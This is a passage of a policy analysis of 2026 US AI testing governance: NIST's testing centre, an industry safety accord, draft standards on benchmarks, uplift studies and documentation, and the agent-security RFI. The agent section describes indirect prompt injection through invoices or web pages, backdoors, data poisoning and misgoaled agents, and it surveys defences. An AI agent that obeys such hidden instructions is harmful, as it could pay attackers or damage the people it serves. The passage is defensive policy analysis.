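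NIST publishes its drafts on AI testing, so the secrecy around this testing framework was a clear departure. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government quickly handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, thought they revealed very little, and called the disclosure "very partly" complete in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Around the end of October, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

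Officials could reasonably withhold test questions, because developers might train models on them and attackers might learn from them. The reasons for keeping the start date or the general criteria secret are less clear.

The White House also became more involved with the centre's staff. In October it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House, and a White House official blamed poor coordination between the two, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the centre. By November, staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

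A centre close to the president can get decisions faster, but it may also struggle to publish an awkward result about a company the White House favours, or a reassuring one about a company it dislikes. Earlier in the year, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of running the centre after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to press reports summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the post.

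### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. It sets out four layers of control over advanced models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
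3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not name a government auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company could pass a different test.

The third layer, outside auditing, is a change in industry's position. In 2024 TechNet called mandatory independent audits premature, and SIIA wanted audits presented only as suggestions. Six companies have now accepted outside auditors in principle, though without the legal requirement that TechNet opposed. IAPS had asked for auditors to have enough access, independence and resources, and the accord leaves most of that unsettled.

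The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. NIST already does this kind of work, but with public comment periods. None of the four layers lets small developers, universities or the public comment on the signatories' standards. If the companies later bring these standards to NIST as established practice, the agency will face pressure to adopt them, because companies regularly ask it to build on what already exists.

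The accord suggests that its steps could become law "over time". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the signatories would then have written the rules in advance, while smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights would have to pay for auditors and committees that the large companies already have. No legislature has passed such a law, so this is speculation, but the concern about costs is fair. A legislature could address it by exempting less capable models, as Schuett and colleagues had suggested for the misuse guidelines.

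Others thought the accord was too weak. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) noted that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should rely so heavily on companies policing themselves, citing recent hacking incidents.

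Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Companies had asked for a single point of contact, but by the end of 2026 they were dealing with NIST's centre, the White House offices behind the secret framework, and the new task force.

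### Close contact and dependence

The strongest argument for working closely with developers is that NIST has no power to demand an unreleased model, so it can test one only if the company agrees. A cooperating company can also provide a version without safeguards, which lets testers see what a thief or a skilled attacker could extract. Tests of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may miss this. The government in turn has knowledge that companies lack, especially about weapons, and much of it is classified.

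In its 2025 submission, Anthropic also argues that the government cannot sensibly decide whether to require tests until it has evidence about the risks, and that it cannot gather that evidence without staff who know how to test. Voluntary cooperation could therefore prepare the way for regulation, but it could also delay regulation indefinitely if companies cite it each time someone proposes a law.

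The centre risks becoming dependent on the firms it tests. A developer unhappy with a finding can submit its next model later, restrict access or withdraw, and the centre has few ways to penalise it. Its staff would have a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asked them to. There is no public evidence that they have softened a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if they had, because they cannot check tests on models they have never seen.

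Hiring experts creates a similar problem, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, as Burns had. A centre will run weaker tests without them, but if it hires them, it has to manage their old loyalties. Giving up equity in a former employer, as Burns did, removes the financial tie but not the personal ones. Publishing the terms of the agreements and summaries of the test results would help with both problems, and would do companies little harm if it left out technical details that could help attackers or competitors.

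Congress could also establish the centre in law. In October 2024 ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter asking it to write AISI into law, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the more than 60 signatories. Lawmakers have drafted bills to do so, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A statute could protect the centre's budget and make it harder for a president to absorb its staff. It would reduce the centre's dependence on developers only if it also gave the centre a right to obtain their models, which the voluntary agreements do not provide.

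## Standards for testing and documenting AI models: how much to publish

NIST's testing centre examines companies' models in private. Since 2025, NIST has also been writing public documents on how to test AI models and what developers should publish about them. Trade associations welcomed NIST's open drafting of some of these documents, but also asked it to let their members disclose less.

### The zero-draft method

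In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", first versions of standards that it will later hand to a private standards organisation. NIST hoped to help standards appear soon enough to keep up with AI while also including expertise from people who don't usually take part in standards work, which is hard to do at the same time.

NIST starts by proposing topics and asking which matter most. For each topic it chooses, it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. Anyone can comment by email, and organisations can host "listening sessions" where people give NIST their views in person. From a list of four topics, NIST chose the testing of AI systems and the public documentation of datasets and models. The other two were a map of AI terminology and a text on measures against the risks of synthetic content.

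The finished drafts are to go to INCITS/AI, a private committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes a draft and the subcommittee accepts it, the subcommittee's members can change anything in it. NIST's 2025 outlines said it expected to have no more influence at that stage than an ordinary contributor. By July 2026 NIST was planning to "contribute heavily", though still as one participant among many.

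A small charity can easily email NIST about a draft, but to defend any changes it won, it would need someone to follow the committee's work, possibly for years.

It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. By the end of July 2026, 16 months after the project began, NIST had produced one full draft and one outline that it had not yet developed into a draft.

### The outline on testing

NIST released the testing outline on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), and took comments until 12 September. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) proposes a general framework instead of prescribing particular methods, because the methods are changing too fast.

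Much of the outline defines terms. "Verification" means checking that a system meets its specification, while "validation" means checking that it suits its intended use. A translation program could meet its specification and still be useless to a hospital if the specification left out medical vocabulary.

NIST also said a test report should explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they apply elsewhere, and why the evaluators made their choices. It wanted the methods section to be more detailed than in other fields because AI systems are harder to take apart and examine.

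The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the zero-draft process "thoughtful and inclusive" and made eight requests, most of which would have lengthened the standard. It wanted red teaming at the core of the text, not in an appendix. It also asked for "purple teaming", in which a system's attackers and defenders work together, and for more on AI agents, monitoring after release, and checks on where a model came from. Its other requests were a severity scale, a clearer distinction between routine assurance and adversarial testing, and industry-specific examples.

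These requests show that the industry doesn't always want shorter guidance. The Chamber represents many companies that buy AI models but don't build any, and buyers benefit when someone has checked a model's origin and tried to make it fail.

Other commenters also broadly supported testing standards. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) called rigorous testing essential for trust in AI. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, reminded NIST that evaluation also includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact.

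Nobody can yet compare these requests with a later version, because NIST still listed the testing text as an outline in July 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a task group in NIST's AI consortium will now work on the text, so the reasons for accepting or rejecting a request may stay private.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft on a related subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a four-stage method for building a test to suit an organisation's own goals. It is a separate document, so it doesn't show what will happen to the Chamber's eight points.

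### The outline on documentation

The dispute over disclosure is clearer in the documentation project, because NIST has published both an outline and a draft. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (September 2025) offered two templates for information developers would make public. The dataset template had six fields and the model template had eight, including intended use, design, training and evaluation.

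NIST wrote that developers "should" fill in every field of the templates. It wanted the description of training to include hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of examples. It also told developers to leave out proprietary information and asked reviewers how strongly the standard should encourage use of the templates.

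On 17 October 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) replied that the model template struck "the right balance", but asked NIST to remove the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters from it. The Chamber also wanted NIST to use less prescriptive language throughout and to build on ISO 42001 and "model cards", the fact sheets that many developers already publish.

The Chamber objected most strongly to detailed documentation of training data. It argued that this could break licences and contracts, expose companies to lawsuits, and put users' personal information at risk.

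BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, sent comments the same day, recommending a tiered approach to documentation, more protection for sensitive proprietary information, and a standard that would work alongside existing transparency efforts. Under a tiered approach, a developer might publish a summary and give more detail to customers or regulators.

CDT, the civil liberties group, wanted NIST to ask for more. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems, putting the standard into practice and data governance (how an organisation manages its data).

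### What the July 2026 draft changed

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) turns the outline into a full draft for NIST. The table compares the outline and the draft on the main requests.

| Request | Outline, September 2025 | Draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less prescriptive language (U.S. Chamber of Commerce) | Developers "should" fill in all eight model fields | One field required, one recommended, six optional |
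| No hyperparameters (U.S. Chamber of Commerce) | Part of the training field | A possible detail in an optional field |
| No algorithm types or model size (U.S. Chamber of Commerce) | Listed as examples | Listed as optional details in an annex |
| Tiers of documentation (BSA) | Different documents for different audiences | The same, plus basic templates that stricter "profiles" can extend |
| Data governance (CDT) | No governance field for datasets | A recommended governance field for datasets |
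| Whole systems (CDT) | Left out | Left out |

The model template requires only one field, which identifies the model. A developer could therefore publish a page that gives a model's name and version number but nothing about its training or testing, and truthfully claim that it conforms to the basic template.

NIST kept the fuller version in an annex of "default profiles", where it adds detailed subfields and asks for more information. In the default profile for models, it recommends at least some information in every main field, much as it had in the outline, but leaves hyperparameters optional there too. Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular use, such as medical datasets, but not one less strict than the basic template.

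A company that claims to follow the standard would have to say whether it follows the basic template or a profile. The two differ enough that a buyer should always ask which one the company means. The basic template sets only the minimum, because a government agency that wanted more information could require a profile in its contracts.

Industry probably had some influence on that minimum, because the Chamber asked for flexibility and the next text was much more flexible. But NIST had raised the question itself and gave its own reason, that the basic templates must work for every kind of organisation and model. In the foreword, NIST credited industry with a more general point, writing that many stakeholders, "most notably from industry", had told it that standard documentation would save time and effort.

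One small edit went against the Chamber. NIST's outline told developers to leave out "legally compromising" information, which a cautious lawyer could apply to almost anything that might help someone sue. The draft changed this to "legally impermissible" information, which covers only what a company is not allowed to publish. Fear of lawsuits is no longer a reason under that sentence to withhold a fact, although a company can still call it proprietary.

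NIST looked for a compromise on training data. Its default profile for datasets recommends describing where the data came from. If there are too many sources to list, a developer can describe the kinds of source and how it chose them. If a model's developer can't reveal a dataset, it should still describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need, "to the extent consistent with the dataset provider's objectives". Under that wording, a company could reveal very little if that were its objective.

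CDT's requests also had mixed results. The new governance field fits its request, but NIST may have added it only to match the model template, which already had one. NIST again excluded whole systems because it thought ways of documenting them were less mature. The filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers is often a separate program, so a reader could have complete documentation of the model and learn nothing about the filter. NIST asked reviewers how it could include such components without covering entire systems.

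Comments on the draft were due by 16 September 2026. NIST asked people who used AI assistants to say so, and to offer advice that an assistant could not easily have produced.

### Three stages of a benchmark test

NIST wrote AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests, as its own guidance, not as a zero draft. In these tests, software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) divides the process into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

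At the first stage, evaluators write down what ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They also record whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026). For example, a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes might look at scores on a medical exam. The exam is only a proxy, since a model could know a lot of medicine and still leave an allergy out of a summary.

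At the second stage, evaluators decide on the test conditions. They have to balance fair comparison between models against conditions that resemble real use. They also need to control costs, because a model often scores higher when it can use more computing time on each question. The decision whether to allow internet access is especially important, since a model with access may find the answers online.

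In the third stage, evaluators should report the uncertainty in a score and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so a rival's higher score of 84% on the same number of questions could easily be due to luck. With 1,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about 2.5 points on either side. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a separate NIST report, covers the statistics further.

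This draft partly provides the guidance on valid measurement that Microsoft requested in 2024. But companies could also influence the draft more directly. NIST wrote that the practices reflect its testing centre's experience of evaluating advanced models with leading American AI organisations. If a company's method entered the draft through that joint work, there would be no letter to compare with the text.

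### Comments that NIST keeps to itself

NIST's centre also said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, though it warned that they might be subject to disclosure. NIST makes submissions on the zero drafts part of the public record. The difference is odd, because AI 800-2 is meant to make AI testing more transparent.

A coalition of civil rights and civil society groups, in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped to help NIST expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents. An average success rate can hide how reliable an agent is. An agent that completes 80% of tasks might fail at the same 20% every time, or it might fail at any task one time in five, and a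 user would need to plan differently for each.

The letters that senders chose to publish are a poor sample of all the letters NIST received. So if NIST drops a recommendation from the final text, nobody outside NIST will be able to tell how many companies opposed it or whether anyone defended it.

NIST does not seem to have finalized the draft yet. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, published its own guidance on automated evaluations, which still linked to NIST's initial draft.

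### Uplift and the need for a control group

Automated benchmarks are less useful when people are part of what evaluators want to measure. In January NIST said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. In November it released SP 2400-801, its draft on evaluating uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

In 2024, OpenAI urged NIST to compare people who use a model with people who don't. Suppose testers ask 50 people to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 20 succeed. That 40% success rate may sound alarming if the procedure resembles a step in making a weapon, but testers can't tell how much the model helped without knowing how many people would succeed without it.

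The testers then give the same task to a control group, another 50 people who have a search engine and textbooks but no model. If 17 of them succeed, or 34%, the uplift is 6 percentage points. If 5 succeed, or 10%, the uplift is 30 points and the model has quadrupled the success rate. The group with the model did equally well in both cases, so the testers could not tell from its result alone whether the model was a serious danger or barely more useful than a search engine and textbooks.

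The testers also need to assign people to the groups at random. If they let volunteers choose, the trained biologists might all pick the model, and the testers would mistake the biologists' skill for uplift.

Even a well-designed study can be too small to give a precise result. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the model might be no help at all or a great deal of help. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take about 700 people in each group, which would be very expensive if the task required laboratory skills. A company that reports "no significant uplift" from a small study may therefore have shown very little, and readers can tell only if it publishes the group sizes.

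They also need to know exactly what the control group could use. Many search engines now show answers written by AI. If the control group sees them, the study no longer compares AI with no AI, and the uplift will look smaller.

### Why publish methods

The strongest reason to publish a method is that other people can repeat the test. If an independent team uses the same model, questions and settings and gets a very different score, someone has made a mistake or one of the scores was luck. If the settings aren't published, the team can't tell whether its score differs because of an error or because it ran a different test.

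Readers can also find some errors without repeating the test. A biologist might notice that an answer marked wrong is correct, and a statistician might notice that a claim rests on only 30 questions. The developer's staff may miss these errors, and they have less reason to look for them when the model scores well.

Published methods also make models easier to compare. Two companies can report scores on a benchmark of the same name but use different questions, allow different numbers of attempts, or give only one of the models internet access. A buyer who sees only the scores might choose the worse product. Ease of comparison is also an argument for standard templates, since a reader comparing 20 models needs to find the same information in the same place each time.

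Openness can help companies too. A small developer with a good model but little name recognition can try to persuade customers by letting them check its results. That may be partly why industry told NIST it wanted standard documentation.

### Why hold some of it back

A test can overstate a model's ability if its questions leak into the training data. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions on some subject, and a benchmark has 100 of them. If the model memorised the answers to 20 of those questions during training, it will get those 20 right plus about half of the other 80, for a score of about 60%. This can happen by accident, because developers collect so much text from the web that a published test can end up in it.

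NIST has accepted this argument in its own work. In the summer of 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on "blind" data, which developers do not see in advance (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The tests run in a closed environment and begin with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme is a modest version of the central testbed that Anthropic requested in 2023.

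Some details are dangerous in themselves. A full set of tasks and model answers from a test about biological weapons could serve as instructions. Even the marking scheme might help an attacker, because it shows which steps matter. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards could also help someone do the same, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep a test secret. All three details that the Chamber wanted to remove concern how a company built its model. Hyperparameters can be valuable because they could save a competitor months of expensive experiments. The type of algorithm is usually much less revealing. To repeat a benchmark test, an outsider needs access to the model, the questions, the settings and the scoring rules, but none of those three details. A company can therefore fully disclose how it tested a model without revealing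 how it trained it.

Training data is harder because protecting a company's secrets conflicts with testing its model well. Outsiders can't check whether test questions leaked into the data without knowing what it contains, but that information could also reveal a commercial strategy, personal details, or the use of copyrighted work. The Chamber presented lawsuits as a drawback of disclosure, but a writer whose books are in the data would see finding out as a benefit. NIST can't settle that dispute in a template, and it was sensible not to treat the risk of a lawsuit as sufficient reason to withhold the information.

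### Parts that can be public on their own

Most of these conflicts shrink if a developer separates the method into parts. The table covers a test that uses confidential questions.

| Part of the method | What can usually be public |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The ability tested, the reason for testing it, and what the result does not cover |
| Conditions | Model version, settings, tools, internet access and attempts per question |
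| People, in an uplift study | Number in each group, their experience, how testers assigned them, and what each group could use |
| Results | Scores with their uncertainty, including disappointing ones |
| Scoring | The rules, but not the answer key if it is dangerous or still in use |
| Questions | A few harmless examples, and the full set once it is no longer in use, if it is safe to release |
| Training data | How the developer searched it for the test questions, and what it found |

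The rows on purpose, conditions, people and results contain almost nothing that would help an attacker or a competitor, but they would be enough for a reader to notice a missing control group, a tiny sample or an unfair comparison. A developer that withholds them as trade secrets should have to explain why.

Even with those parts published, outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly and must trust that the hidden questions are good. Developers can reduce the need for trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question set before the test. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions but lets an inspector confirm later that nobody swapped them. Developers can also let an independent evaluator see everything and publish a verdict.

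In the July 2026 draft's default profile for models, Amironesei and Dunietz included an optional field for third-party evaluations, where a developer can state who tested the model, what they examined and how much access they had. NIST could change the field from optional to recommended without asking any company to reveal how it trained its model.

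## The 2026 request for information on AI agent security

In January 2026, NIST's testing centre (then CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents, the same month it released its draft on benchmark tests. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can send an email, change a database or pay a bill. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools to act with. Some agents direct several others, and companies can run agents with little or no human oversight.

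Suppose a company has an agent handle its invoices. The model reads each invoice and decides whether to pay, and the scaffolding passes the decision to the bank. If someone hides a false instruction in an invoice and the model follows it, the company can lose money before any employee sees the invoice.

### What CAISI asked

CAISI published the RFI on 8 January and took comments for 60 days, until 9 March. That was 17 days longer than NIST had allowed for its much broader RFI under President Biden's order. CAISI asked only about agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside the agent itself. It left out ordinary chatbots and the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

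The request sought information about problems that come from the AI model inside an agent, rather than ordinary software flaws. An attacker might corrupt the model's training data, or hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read later (indirect prompt injection). An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A model might also do damage by pursuing the wrong goal, even if nobody has tampered with it.

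The RFI had 24 questions in five groups, ranging from threats and defences to where government help was most urgent. CAISI asked what documentation from model developers would help the companies that build agents on their models. It also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities "if made mandatory or public", so companies could argue for or against disclosure.

CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for people with "limited bandwidth". It also promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time "without change or redaction", a promise it did not make for its benchmark draft.

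### 80 comments, 535 documents or 930 submissions

Sources give different figures for the size of the docket. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest for the Technology Policy Institute, counted "over 80 substantive comments", and the document numbers in their list run up to 535. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, reported, citing the docket, that more than 930 organisations and individuals had submitted comments.

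Neither source explains the gap, but the figures probably count different things. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't define "substantive", and they chose filings they found noteworthy. Their list of just over 70 leaves out some serious replies, including those from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and from Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), researchers at the think tank Center for a New American Security, in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. The 930 may include duplicates and irrelevant submissions, which NIST had not promised to post.

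About three quarters of the filings in the digest come from companies and their associations. The share for the whole docket is unknown because nobody has sorted the other submissions by sender.

The short list of nine priority questions may have helped some groups more than others. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the communications company Twilio, the software company Autodesk and the consultancy PwC answered all 24 questions. ACT, an association that represents small app developers, answered five of the priority questions. OpenAI had ample staff but answered only 12 questions, including all nine priority ones.

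### Extend what exists

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing guidance to agents instead of building a separate framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam name Amazon, Microsoft, ITI, the electronics company Hitachi and the telecoms association USTelecom among those who wanted this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same request, so it did not come only from industry.

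Most of them had in mind "profiles" of the AI risk framework or "overlays" for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay explains how to apply existing controls to a particular technology. For example, SP 800-53 already includes a control that limits users to the access they need. An overlay could explain how to apply it to an agent that books travel in the morning and edits contracts in the afternoon.

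The approach saves work for companies that already follow the older texts. However, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings but were not designed for risks from the model itself. An overlay that only restated old controls would miss these risks.

The request is also poor evidence of influence, however many people made it, because commenters were largely endorsing what NIST had already planned. In 2025, before the RFI, NIST outlined plans for overlays that would adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems, as TechTarget's *Safeguards emerge to address security for AI* reported. In the RFI, CAISI listed six existing NIST texts and asked which guidelines were most relevant.

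Trade associations also repeated their usual request for voluntary, flexible guidance. TechNet cited aviation as a model, saying that regulators there set standards for outcomes without mandating uniform designs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The comparison only partly supports TechNet's position, since aviation regulators can ground an aircraft that fails to meet the standard and TechNet did not want NIST's guidance to become a premature mandate.

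### What individual companies wanted

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both raised a problem with how federal law and NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, define a security incident. The definitions were written with intruders in mind, and both companies thought they did not fit an agent that has permission to use a system and then causes harm with it. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier $40,000 through its own mistake, nobody has broken in, so staff who follow these definitions may not report it.

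Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. OpenAI's three extra answers covered multi-agent systems, research priorities and areas where government should work with industry, but Wallsten and Oh Lam don't highlight a specific request from the company.

Amazon mainly recommended putting security outside the model. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a "security box", a set of fixed rules that every action by an agent has to pass through. If an attacker persuaded the invoice agent to pay $50,000, a separate program that blocks any payment above $500 would still stop it. The reasoning is strong, because a language model can ignore an instruction it has followed a thousand times, while the separate program applies the same rule every time. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited research in which attackers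 got past models' own defences more than 90% of the time.

Amazon also wanted companies to give agents more freedom only as they prove reliable, and to reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences. If people have to approve everything, they start to click "yes" without reading. But a company might classify too many actions as routine, so the benefit depends on who decides which actions need approval. Docusign, which sells electronic signature software, gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

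The Frontier Model Forum called prompt injection "currently unsolved". It asked for research or guidance in five areas:

- how to grant agents access to tools
- how several agents should interact securely
- how to resist prompt injection, with tests in highly realistic settings
- how to make agents reliable enough for high-stakes work
- how to evaluate agents with methods that others can repeat

The Frontier Model Forum put more weight than Amazon on combining fixed controls with defences that can reason about a situation. This may be partly because Amazon rents out the infrastructure agents run on, while the Forum represents companies that build the models. The two positions are compatible, and Amazon also recommends some defences inside the model's own processing.

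Industry and academics wanted much the same thing on reliability. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail ten times a day at 99.9% and about once every ten days at 99.999%.

The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute filed a joint response asking for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples. They also wanted reference material to help the financial industry deal securely with other parties' agents and systems. Examples can make guidance less technology-neutral in practice, because a bank's compliance staff may find it safest to copy the one example that NIST published.

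ACT asked NIST not to assume that every company has the computing capacity of a giant cloud provider. If guidance calls for continuous monitoring of every action, a firm of six people may be unable to afford what Amazon can do cheaply. TechNet also touched on competition, asking for agent identification systems to be interoperable so that they would not lock out new participants. Wallsten and Oh Lam therefore slightly overstate the case when they call ACT the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly.

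### Why agents need an identity

Many commenters wanted agents to have their own identities. Agents often use an employee's login, so if an agent makes a payment, the company's records show that the employee made it. The agent can also open everything the employee can, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out too.

An agent with its own identity would carry a digital credential that identifies it and whoever it acts for. A bank's system would check the credential (authentication) and then look up what the agent may do (authorisation), such as paying known suppliers up to $500. If the agent misbehaved, the company could cancel its credential within seconds.

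Commenters broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, were a good foundation but incomplete for agents. They disagreed more about what to build on them. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an Agent Name Service that ties each agent's identity to a domain. Okta, an identity company, wanted agents to be "first-class digital identities". HAI.AI offered its own system for signing agents' messages. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains identity standards for websites, also replied, in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

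In a separate NIST consultation on the same subject, the password manager company 1Password said that identity was "not a single problem" while it was developing its own identity architecture, according to its executives (DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*). Amazon also sells identities for agents, as part of a product that implements its recommendations.

A company that has spent years on a problem will often sell the solution it believes in, so these interests don't discredit the advice. But they are a reason NIST should compare each proposal with rival proposals and with the views of people who have nothing to sell. The bankers' request for neutral guidance deserves extra weight on this question because banks will mostly be buying identity systems.

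### How one design could keep rivals out

Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses will become the default that other firms have to build for. This could happen without any company behaving badly, for example if NIST bases its guidance on a design in which every agent must appear in a particular kind of registry.

1. Companies that already use such a registry can advertise that they follow NIST's guidance on the day it comes out.
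2. A company with a different design has to rebuild its product. If the work takes three engineers six months, a firm with 3,000 engineers will barely notice. A firm with six engineers loses a quarter of its engineering time for the year.
3. Government agencies, banks and insurers start to ask for the NIST design in contracts and questionnaires, and the voluntary text becomes a condition of doing business.
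4. Websites and payment services accept credentials from the registry because most agents carry them. They have little reason to support anything else.
5. A newcomer invents a safer design. Customers can't use it, because the services their agents deal with don't recognise it.
6. The firms behind the original design know it best and have the most staff to send to meetings when NIST revises it. If one of them also runs the registry, it can charge everyone else a fee.

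The fourth step does the most damage because a small firm can recover from a one-off cost but can't persuade thousands of services to accept a second kind of credential.

But having no standard could be worse for small developers. With 50 agent makers and 200 online services, the worst case is 10,000 separate arrangements, one for each possible pairing. With one shared standard, each of the 250 companies does the work once. Large companies can manage many separate arrangements, so an open standard may help a newcomer more than it helps large companies.

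The effect on competition therefore depends on how NIST writes the standard. NIST could specify the result, such as cancelling a credential within a minute, and let companies choose the method. It could prefer designs that are free for anyone to use. Before finalizing the draft, it could also ask a team of five or six people to implement it, to test ACT's concern.

### Does a fragmented market prevent capture?

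Regulatory capture means an agency comes to serve the industry it deals with instead of the public. Wallsten and Oh Lam think it is unlikely here for now. The filings came from model developers, cloud platforms, identity companies and makers of monitoring tools, and Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that no layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. They see a greater risk in the standards process itself, which may turn one firm's design into a requirement for everyone.

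The docket gives the first claim some support, because companies asked for different things and a rival is likely to notice when another firm's proposal describes that firm's own product. But the variety of filings does not show how concentrated the market is. One dominant company and ten tiny competitors would still send eleven letters, and Wallsten and Oh Lam give no market shares.

Some companies also work in several layers. AWS describes its own products for isolating agents, giving them identities, controlling their tools and recording what they do, and it runs the models too. Competitors can use the parts that are open source, including Firecracker, its software for keeping agents in separate virtual machines. Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, also asked for virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter form of separation in which programs share the core of one operating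 system. There are sound security reasons for this preference, but a strict rule would favour companies that already use virtual machines.

Rivals can also want the same thing. Associations for software, telecoms, electronics and app companies all urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary and not too prescriptive. Their members compete, but that did not protect NIST from this shared preference for lighter obligations. Competition protects NIST best when one company's gain is another's loss, as in the choice of an identity design.

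The reasoning behind the second claim is stronger. Even if NIST ignored lobbying and picked the best design on its merits, the companies already using that design would gain. But NIST has not yet picked one. The candidates listed in Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* include OAuth and OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to tools. These are open specifications, so a company can adopt one without buying a competitor's product.

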